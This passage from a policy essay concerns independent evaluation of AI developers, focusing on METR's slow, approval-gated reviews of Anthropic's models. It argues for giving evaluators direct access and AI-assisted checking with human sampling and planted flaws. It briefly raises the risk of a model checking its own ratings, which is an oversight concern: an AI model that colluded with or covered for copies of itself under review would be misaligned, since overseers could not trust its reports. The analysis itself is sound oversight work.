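Developers reply that outsiders can't see enough to judge. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this takes direct evidence from inside companies. McCandlish likewise says outsiders struggle to tell how fast things are moving, because most of the research happens inside the leading laboratories.

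That is true, but developers decide how much outsiders see. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says the public evidence on automated AI research depends almost fully on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. When METR was given access, it took about 11 weeks to reach conclusions that McCandlish says largely match his own. Lack of access is therefore a better argument for giving evaluators access than for doing without them.

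The stronger objection is that independent reviews are too slow. METR began reviewing the February report on 6 March and published its review in May. The review covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and by then Anthropic had the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. In November, METR gave its verdict on Anthropic's models as of 15 July. Anthropic had meanwhile finished training two more, known as Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express. If progress really is twice as fast as it was a year ago, a four-month review now falls as far behind as an eight-month review did then.

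AI could help evaluators keep up. An outside team could have its own model read the developer's transcripts and have people check a sample, much as the developer does. But if the team uses Claude to check Claude's ratings of Claude, the original problem returns. Using another developer's model would solve only part of it, so the evaluator would still need people and planted flaws.

Some of the delay also comes from waiting for the developer's approval, not from reading. METR sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April, then waited for the company to approve publication. An on-site evaluator could recheck 400 of Claude's ratings in a week or two, but the public would learn the results just as late if the developer could still take a month to approve the text.
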